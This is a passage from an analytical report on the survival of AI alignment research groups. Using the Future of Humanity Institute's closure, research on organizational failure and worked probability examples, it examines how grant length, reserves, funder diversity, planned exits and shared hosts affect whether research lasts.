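| Long-range futures | Anders Sandberg joined a new center for futures research, with most of the results still awaiting publication in a book |
| Worldwide COVID-19 forecasts | The planned expansion never happened |
| Training for young researchers | The hiring freeze stopped new intakes in 2020 |

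Several of the best-known researchers kept working on similar subjects. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Toby Ord and Eric Drexler were working on AI governance and that Stuart Armstrong had cofounded a startup to build safe AI. Jan Leike, who had left years earlier, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Owain Evans and two junior researchers created a test of AI truthfulness that is still in use.

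These careers show that people and ideas can outlast an institute, but not that they usually do. Ough and Sandberg mostly follow people who became prominent, and neither traces all 40 staff from FHI's peak, so both could easily have missed someone who left research in 2022.

FHI also shrank slowly. By June 2022, almost two years before it closed, it had only as many staff as in 2017. Its researchers had time to look for jobs, and the field was growing while they looked. A group that runs out of money in a month, or closes when the field is shrinking, would probably lose more.

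Many of the alumni would have left even if FHI had stayed open. It used contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired, so its staff were always moving on to other organizations. When FHI closed, the field lost the people it would have trained next, who do not appear in any account of what happened to its staff.

FHI's training would be hard to replace. It started its Research Scholars Programme in 2018 because too many job applicants had narrow interests and did not connect their work with other people's. The program gave young researchers two years to work across subjects alongside experienced colleagues. Former staff also doubt that a new institute could recreate FHI by copying its structure, because so much depended on who was there and how they treated unusual ideas.

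The forecasting project is the clearest loss, though FHI was still open at the time. Jan Kulveit had led COVID-19 forecasts during the first wave and wanted to extend them worldwide to warn of a possible second wave. A donor offered the money, but Ough reports that the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because the project would have hired outside software engineers.

Some knowledge is still at risk. FHI's papers remain available, and Sandberg has recorded much of what its staff learned about running it. But most of the results on the physical limits of future civilizations were due to appear in Sandberg's book, *Grand Futures*. If he doesn't finish it, other researchers may have to redo the work.

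### When staying open is worse

In 1989, Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker coined the term "permanently failing organizations" for organizations that perform badly for years without closing. They argued that many people benefit from an organization's existence whether or not it does its job well. For example, employees want to keep their jobs, and residents want to keep their town's factory. If these people have more influence than those who want better results, the organization can survive indefinitely.

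A permanently failing alignment group could survive because its staff need salaries, its donors don't want to admit a mistake and its friends in the field enjoy its seminars, even if none of them believes the research is useful. Unlike zombies in Searing's sense, which have given up their mission, such a group may still work hard at its mission, which makes it harder to recognize and more expensive to keep open.

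Sandberg warned that organizations can become "self-perpetuating users of resources", but thought that FHI had closed before this happened. FHI's director, Nick Bostrom, however, told Ough that it would have been better to close the institute in 2019 or 2020. Much of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy gave FHI in 2018 went unspent because of the limits on hiring. The governance team, which left Oxford in 2021 to escape the same restrictions, did well as an independent organization.

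This comparison suggests that FHI's other teams might have achieved more if they had left too. But the governance team may have had better prospects to begin with, because interest in its subject was growing quickly. FHI's senior staff considered leaving Oxford but stayed, partly because they valued the connection with the university. An independent FHI might have had trouble attracting the same people.

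A leading group can also discourage newcomers. In 2019 Azoulay and colleagues reported that after eminent life scientists died, their collaborators published much less in the field, while non-collaborators published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers were also unusually likely to be highly cited. Something similar could happen in alignment if one group's approach dominates a topic and its members advise the funders. Closing such a group might increase the variety of research even if its own work was good.

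Showing that a group is permanently failing requires evidence about its effect on other people's work. It would be a bad sign if researchers elsewhere had stopped using its results and its former staff regularly did better work after leaving. A low publication count would be weak evidence, because some good research takes years and some groups deliberately publish little. The success of former staff would not be enough either, since the most capable people may have left first.

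A study of FHI could measure the effect of a closure more carefully. A researcher could start with the 2019 staff list, to include people who later left the field, and compare their work before and after they left FHI. A comparison with 2019 staff at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which FHI helped create and which had the same main subject, would show how much of any change came from wider trends in the field. With only about 40 people from FHI, the study could detect a large fall in output, but probably not one as small as the 5% to 8% that Azoulay and colleagues found among coauthors.

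## What funders can do to make research last

A funder who wants alignment research to last can try to keep groups open with longer grants and larger reserves. It can also help their work continue after they close, through final grants, mergers and good archives. The best mix depends partly on how far ahead the funder is planning.

The table shows how many of 50 groups would still be open after three, five and ten years.

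| Hazard rate per year | Open after 3 years | Open after 5 years | Open after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 47 | 45 | 41 |
| 5% | 43 | 39 | 30 |
| 10% | 36 | 30 | 17 |

Halving the yearly closure rate from 5% to 2.5% would keep three or four more of the 50 groups open after three years, and about nine more after ten. Even if 10% closed each year, the groups would do about 90% as much work over three years as they would with no closures, but only about 65% as much over ten years.

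A funder who expects the most important work to happen in the next three years has little reason to spend much on making organizations last. Coefficient Giving is partly in this position. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking writes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years. Money given now is therefore worth more than money given in two years, since groups need time to hire and plan. But the writer also thinks most of the work would be worth doing if AI developed more slowly, and only one of the organization's AI teams plans specifically for AI arriving that soon.

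### Grant length

A group on one-year grants needs six renewals to reach its seventh year, while a group on three-year grants needs two. If funders wrongly refuse a good group 5% of the time at each renewal, its chance of avoiding a wrongful refusal is 74% with one-year grants and 90% with three-year grants.

This is the main argument for long grants among people who think funding is too fragile. People who think too few groups close will worry that funders will keep paying for poor work. If a group goes wrong in the first year of a three-year grant, the funder pays for two more years of poor work, compared with one more if it goes wrong in the second year and none if it goes wrong in the third, so the average waste is about a year.

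Funding a group that has gone wrong could waste more than refusing a good one, or less, depending on how often each happens. If 5% of groups go wrong each year, three-year grants waste about 5% of the funder's money. They also reduce wrongful refusals from 5% of groups a year to about 1.7%. If each closure loses a year of a group's work, as in the earlier estimate, that saves about 3.3% of the groups' work. On these numbers long grants are slightly worse, but they would be better if funders wrongly refused 10% of good groups a year. A funder could also keep the right to end a long grant early after a serious failure.

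Among the AIDS organizations that Chambré and Fatt studied, 82% of those with public funding were still operating in 2002, compared with 39% of those that relied on private donors, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. This may be partly because stronger organizations won public contracts. But public agencies also kept funding some organizations that performed badly, for political reasons. One with serious financial problems got the city to reverse its decision to cancel a contract.

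Some funders hope that longer grants will encourage riskier research. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) asked American professors how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their work. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not professors without tenure. Longer grants also made professors overall less concerned with speed, which could be a drawback for a funder who thinks time is short.

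All these effects were small. A grant 15% to 30% longer or larger changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The average professor would give up about $50,000 of a grant for one more year to spend the rest. Myers and Tham conclude that researchers value money much more than time. But grant length may matter more to the staff of an alignment nonprofit, whose salaries, unlike those of most professors, depend on grants.

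Alignment funders mostly make grants of one to three years. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered one or two years of funding, with possible renewal. Its largest grants to established groups that year included more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

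### Runway and reserves

A group with $600,000 that spends $100,000 a month has six months of runway. It needs enough runway to last until the next grant arrives, or to close in an orderly way if the funder declines.

Even a short gap between grants can do lasting damage. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied university labs with an R01, a grant that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually awards for four or five years. Among grants that the NIH eventually renewed, it compared labs that got the new money on time with labs that waited more than 30 days. Over a fifth of the renewed grants had such a gap.

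In labs with a single R01, a funding gap raised the chance that a staff member would have no job in the United States by three percentage points, or about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. About half of these people seem to have left the country, and most of them published less. Graduate students and postdocs were affected most, while professors kept their jobs. Staff who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues in labs without a gap.

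Every lab in the study won its renewal, so the delay caused the damage, not a judgment that the work was poor. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, so a bridging grant has to be ready before the old grant runs out. Tham and colleagues interviewed one lab leader whose technician had taken another job by the time the funding came through.

An alignment group can easily face a wait this long. Lightcone Commons, the joint funding round that began in 2026, plans to make grants every three months, but applications are due two months before each decision. A group that just missed the deadline of 23 August 2026 would hear back around 23 January 2027. Funders then have two months to pay, so the group could wait seven months for its money, and six months of runway would not be enough.

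A shared reserve can protect groups for less money than separate reserves. Suppose 50 groups each spend $1 million a year, and a funder wants each to have an extra six months of runway. Separate reserves would take $25 million, most of which would sit unused. If each group has a 10% chance of needing the extra money in a given year, about five will need it. A shared reserve of $5 million could cover ten groups, which would be enough in 99% of years. But this works only if the groups get into trouble independently. If a large funder left, nearly all of them would need the reserve at once.

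Lightcone Commons has a small version of a shared reserve. Funders can give trusted people a budget to make grants without waiting for the next round. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the project then wins money in the round, the first $10,000 it wins goes back to that person's budget. If the project wins nothing, the budget shrinks, so the grant in effect insures the project against a refusal.

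A reserve protects weak groups as well as good ones. The evidence that it prevents closures is also mixed, since Henson found no clear link between runway and survival among American nonprofits. The NIH results support the narrower claim that money available during a funding gap keeps trained people in research.

### Large gifts with no restrictions

A funder can also give one large sum and let the group decide when to spend it. MacKenzie Scott is the best-known donor to do this, giving more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organizations in five years. Recipients could use the money for anything, with no deadline. Among the recipients that the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP) studied, the median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the recipient's budget in the previous year.

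Other funders feared that recipients would fall off a "financial cliff" when the money ended (Beasley, 2023, *Some funders skeptical of MacKenzie Scott's philanthropic giving style*). To test such fears, Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues surveyed 813 leaders for CEP and compared recipients' tax filings with those of nonprofits of similar size, field and income mix (2025, *Breaking the Mold*).

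Two years after the gift, the median recipient had twice as many months of spending in reserve as the median comparison nonprofit. Half of the leaders said fundraising had become easier, and only 7% said a funder had told them it was ending its support because of the gift. Seven percent expected a lot of difficulty paying for the work once the gift was gone, and 21% expected some. Leaders of smaller organizations were no more worried than the rest.

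Most recipients had not yet spent all of their gift, however. The median organization that received its gift in 2020 had spent 60% of it by mid-2024, and the median 2022 recipient had spent 30%. Recipients' spending rose by nearly 50% in two years, compared with about 25% at the other nonprofits. For an organization that began with a budget of $7 million, that difference is about $1.75 million a year, which it would have to find elsewhere when the gift runs out.

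Scott also chose organizations with stable finances and experienced leaders, so some would probably have done well anyway. The median recipient had 50 staff, ten times as many as the median group on McAleese's list. CEP had received $10 million from Scott, although other donors paid for the study. The results are good evidence that well-run organizations save much of a large gift, but weak evidence about whether such a gift would help a five-person research group last longer.

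The drop in funding when a very large grant ends could be steeper in alignment, where few funders can replace it. Redwood Research will spend more than $35 million a year if it spreads its new money evenly. On Manifund's list of AI safety funders, only three besides Coefficient Giving expected to give away that much in total in 2026. A group would be safer if it saved part of such a grant, or spent it on computing power it could later cut, than if it hired as many permanent staff as the grant allowed.

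### How many funders a group needs

Suppose a group has three funders who each renew with a probability of 0.9, and it can continue if any two of them do. If they decide independently, its chance of continuing is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

A group with only one funder has a 90% chance of staying open in each round of renewals. After five rounds, its chance of still being open is 59%, compared with 87% for the group with three funders. But if the three funders always make the same decision, that group's chance in each round is also 90%.

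The group also has to be able to live on two thirds of its income for the extra funders to protect it. If it has hired so many people that it needs all three grants, and it can't cut those costs, its chance of surviving falls to 0.9³, or 0.729, which is worse than with a single funder.

More independent funders could also satisfy people who think too few groups close. Suppose a group needs renewals from two of its three funders, and each independently renews with probability *p*. The group then continues with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is higher than *p* when *p* is above one half and lower when it is below. A weak group that each funder would renew only 40% of the time has a 35% chance of continuing. Having several independent funders therefore tends to keep good groups open and close weak ones, because one funder's mistake matters less.

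Having more funders takes more staff time. Applicants in AI safety may fill in slightly different forms for five funders that all ask the same questions, according to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announced a public database of projects seeking money. If each funder takes four weeks of work a year, as in the earlier example, a five-person group with three funders spends eight more weeks a year than a group with one. The two extra funders reduce its risk of closing by 7.2 percentage points. If a closure loses a year of the group's work, or about 250 working weeks, the lower risk saves 18 weeks on average.

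The extra funders are therefore worth the trouble if they are fully independent, but not if the three funders decide alike more than about 56% of the time.

Nobody has measured how often alignment funders make the same decisions, but there is reason to think they often do. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars, with only a "tiny number" of advisers who can find and check projects for them. Donors who hire the same adviser may fund and reject the same projects.

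Conditions on gifts can also make one funder's money depend on another's. The tentative list for the first round of Lightcone Commons included $10 million from Jaan Tallinn, on condition that others gave $10 million. The others had offered about $14 million, including about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. If Moskovitz had withdrawn, the remaining offers would have totaled about $9 million, just short of the condition, and the round might have lost Tallinn's money too.

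Other features of the platform have the opposite effect. One application reaches every funder, which saves staff time, and no funder can block another's grant. Donors can also use their own evaluators instead of the platform's.

The number of large funders seems to be growing. Manifund's estimates imply that AI safety funding was as concentrated in 2025 as if it had come from 1.8 equal funders, and that this number would rise to about 2.6 in 2026. (Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other.) Another source is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in July 2025. The institute announced the project's first 60 grants and brought its total funding to £27 million, with money from governments, companies and foundations. But if one panel chooses all the grantees, an applicant still gets only one decision from all those backers.

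### Planned endings

Funders can preserve a good deal of research by ending their support carefully. This should appeal to both sides of the debate over closures, since even people who want more groups to close need those groups' staff and results to end up somewhere useful.

Many foundations handle their exits from a field badly. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Kibbe, 2017) quotes an earlier finding that it is "disconcertingly common" for foundations to leave with little notice and unclear reasons. *When Shift Happens* (Bell, Teleki and Vazquez, 2025), written by three people who work at foundations, warns that a poor exit can take grantees by surprise.

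Advance notice matters because finding another funder takes time. If a group has a 40% chance of finding one in any six months, its chance of replacing the money is 40% with six months' notice, 64% with a year and 87% with two years. Each extra six months helps less than the one before, and the funder has to keep paying for work it has decided to stop funding.

The right amount of notice depends on why the funder is leaving. A foundation that changes its strategy may be dropping excellent groups, as MacArthur did in nuclear security, so it has good reason to give them two years' notice. A funder that drops one group because its research is poor has less reason to pay for a long search for new funders. It might pay for a few months so that staff can finish their papers and look for jobs.

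A final grant doesn't solve the problem by itself. The Dorothy A. Johnson Center for Philanthropy (2019) surveyed nonprofits and foundations about funders' exits and found that general support, especially as a last grant, was hard for nonprofits to replace. The finding is tentative, because only 26 of the 273 nonprofits invited completed the survey, but it is plausible, since many other funders prefer to pay for particular projects. A departing funder could help by introducing the group to people who might pay for its rent and accounting.

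A funder that plans to stop giving can also help by telling a group's other funders early. In an article on exits, CEP notes that a group may use one donor's money to qualify for matching grants from others, so it can lose both at once if that donor leaves. Funders who require a match could allow a grace period when this happens.

A merger can preserve a team as well as its results. Timaeus, a small research group started in 2023, later joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to form Resolution, a large nonprofit. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates Resolution's founding to June 2026 and its first big grant to the following month. A list of organizations would show that Timaeus had disappeared, but its research has far more money than before. Mergers work less well when the two teams disagree about what to study, and a funder who forces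 them to merge may get a larger group with two missions.

The closing of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) shows how a funder can plan its own closure. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that applicants who had agreed to share their applications did not need to reapply to Lightcone Commons. The LTFF gave a quarter of its balance, about $0.9 million, to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, so the new team could make grants before raising its own money. The LTFF's former head is advising the new team.

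The new fund did not keep the old name, because its managers had not yet earned the LTFF's reputation. That was honest, but new funders, like other new organizations, face a liability of newness. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that its evaluation of the LTFF could not be used to judge the successor. Longview Philanthropy closed its Emerging Challenges Fund at about the same time, so small donors lost two familiar options.

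Archiving a group's research costs less than merging the group with another. Paying one member of a five-person group for three months to publish its data, code and failed experiments would cost about 5% of the group's yearly salaries. The failed experiments may be the most valuable part, since another team could otherwise spend a year repeating them. A funder can ask for this archive when it makes the first grant, while the group still has money and staff.

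Some projects could have an end date from the start. A three-year project to test one method doesn't need to become an institution, and its staff can plan their next jobs from the first day. The drawbacks are that staff may leave early and that, if the project is going well, they have to persuade someone to extend it.

A stopping rule is more flexible. The funder and the group agree in advance what result would lead them to stop, which makes it harder for either to invent excuses later. But the rule is only as good as the result they choose. Suppose a funder supports 100 projects for two years, and 20 of them would succeed with three more years. Funding all 100 for five years takes 500 project-years, or 25 for each success.

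Now suppose that 15 of the 20 future successes and 24 of the 80 failures show a promising sign after two years, and the funder stops the rest. The funder loses five successes, but each of the other 15 takes only about 21 project-years. If the sign is worthless and the rule stops half of each group, each remaining success takes 35. This second case illustrates the concern in *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations* that ending projects on weak early evidence can be worse than never ending any.

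Alignment has no agreed measure of progress, so a stopping rule should depend on something the funder and the group can both check, such as whether another team has reproduced the group's main result.

### Shared services

A small group can hand much of its paperwork to a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives grants on the group's behalf and usually charges a fee. If the fee is 5%, a group with $1 million a year would pay $50,000, which is probably less than a finance manager would cost.

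Nonprofit Quarterly (2014) suggests that small nonprofits should also band together to share risks and bargain with a funder they all depend on. Alignment groups could, for example, jointly ask Coefficient Giving for a standard notice period, which one group might be afraid to ask for alone.

But a shared host can fail, and many groups can lose money when it does. The Federation of Neighborhood Centers in Philadelphia closed its sponsorship program at the end of 2025. Twenty-four groups lost a total of $426,081, according to a financial review described in WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’*. The groups' campaign puts the loss at $719,812 across 62 organizations.

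The federation had collected its clients' money without properly tracking how it was spent, so some clients' savings went to pay the bills of clients that had none. Nobody outside could see the shortfall until bills and salaries went unpaid. One client, a youth employment project with a budget of about $800,000, closed for good.

*Vanishing Act*, in Nonprofit Quarterly, describes an earlier and larger case, the International Humanities Center in California, which still held more than 200 projects when it failed. By early 2012 its website was down and nobody answered its phones. Common Dreams (2012) put the total loss at about $1 million. That averaged less than $5,000 per group, but some groups could no longer pay their staff.

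Open Collective Foundation closed its sponsorship program much more carefully. Its board announced the decision in February 2024. According to a notice from its program officer, Mike Strode, the sponsored groups could accept donations until 15 March, keep employees until 30 June, and spend or move their money until 30 September. They could close, transfer to another sponsor or give their funds to another charity. In October, Open Collective Foundation (2024) reported that the program had ended on schedule, with one employee left to finish the work. Even so, the groups had only a few weeks to find another way to receive donations.

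Funders who use a shared host can reduce the danger by requiring the host to keep each group's money in a separate account and send the group a monthly statement. They can also pay for an independent audit and spread their grantees across two or three hosts. These measures are inexpensive compared with losing a dozen groups in one week.

A host can also limit what a group does. The LTFF was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and some of the grants its head most wanted to make, such as those to individuals and companies, created legal risks for the center. The head began avoiding proposals that would be difficult for the host, and gave this as one reason for leaving. Oxford's rules did much more harm to the Future of Humanity Institute. Before joining a host, a group should find out what the host won't allow and how to leave.

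### The case for many small bets

Funders who expect a few great successes to pay for many failures would rather start many groups and let most of them end.

Long grants to established groups do not help people who have not yet started one. The Transformative AI Fund aims to help new projects begin. EA Funds expects the fund's grants to be typically below $150,000, and expects most to achieve little. It believes that the field is about to receive far more money than its organizations can use, and that a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a new project begins.

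Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* offers Timaeus as proof that small bets work. Manifund's regranting program gives individuals a budget to make grants as they see fit, and in 2023 four of them gave Timaeus $143,000 to get started. Three years later, Timaeus became part of Resolution, which received $160 million. Manifund calculates that if the $143,000 had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the program had given out in total.

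The calculation counts money raised as research done. It also depends mostly on one later decision by Coefficient Giving, which could turn out to be wrong. But it shows that a small early grant can matter a great deal, and that the people who made this one saw promise in Timaeus before the largest funder had funded it at that scale.

A funder needs to make many such bets for the strategy to work. Suppose 2% of small grants lead to a major group. The chance of getting no major group is then 67% with 20 grants and 13% with 100. The LTFF made more than 820 grants, averaging about $43,000, so it could expect some large successes. Its successor has about $1 million so far, enough for 20 grants of $50,000, and could easily have no large successes even with excellent judgment.

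Small grants also take a lot of staff time to choose, which is part of the reason Coefficient Giving has moved toward large ones. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks came in 2026. It says that a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its work, and one large grant takes less time than hundreds of small ones. Its grant to Resolution nearly equaled the $168 million it had committed to technical AI safety, security and training in all of 2024. Through *Project Tailwind*, it is also looking for people to found ambitious new organizations, and it offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

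The Resolution grant gives its funder, Coefficient Giving, some protection if the project goes badly, because part of the money is conditional. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The grant process took six weeks. But Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, so the organization would be at risk if Coefficient Giving changed its mind. Resolution plans to raise money from several sources once it has results.

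A funder can combine the two approaches by giving new groups short, small grants and giving longer, larger ones to those that do well. This fits the sorting explanation of why young groups close. In the earlier example of 50 weak and 50 strong groups, a three-year grant made at founding has a 50% chance of going to a weak group. If the funder waits five years to make the grant, the chance falls to 27%, even if it picks at random from the survivors.

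Short grants leave people least secure at the start, when a gap in pay can push them out of research. A funder could reduce that risk by promising to decide on renewal at least three months before the first grant ends, and by paying for three more months if it decides not to renew. For a one-year grant, this would raise the cost of each group it turned down by up to a quarter.
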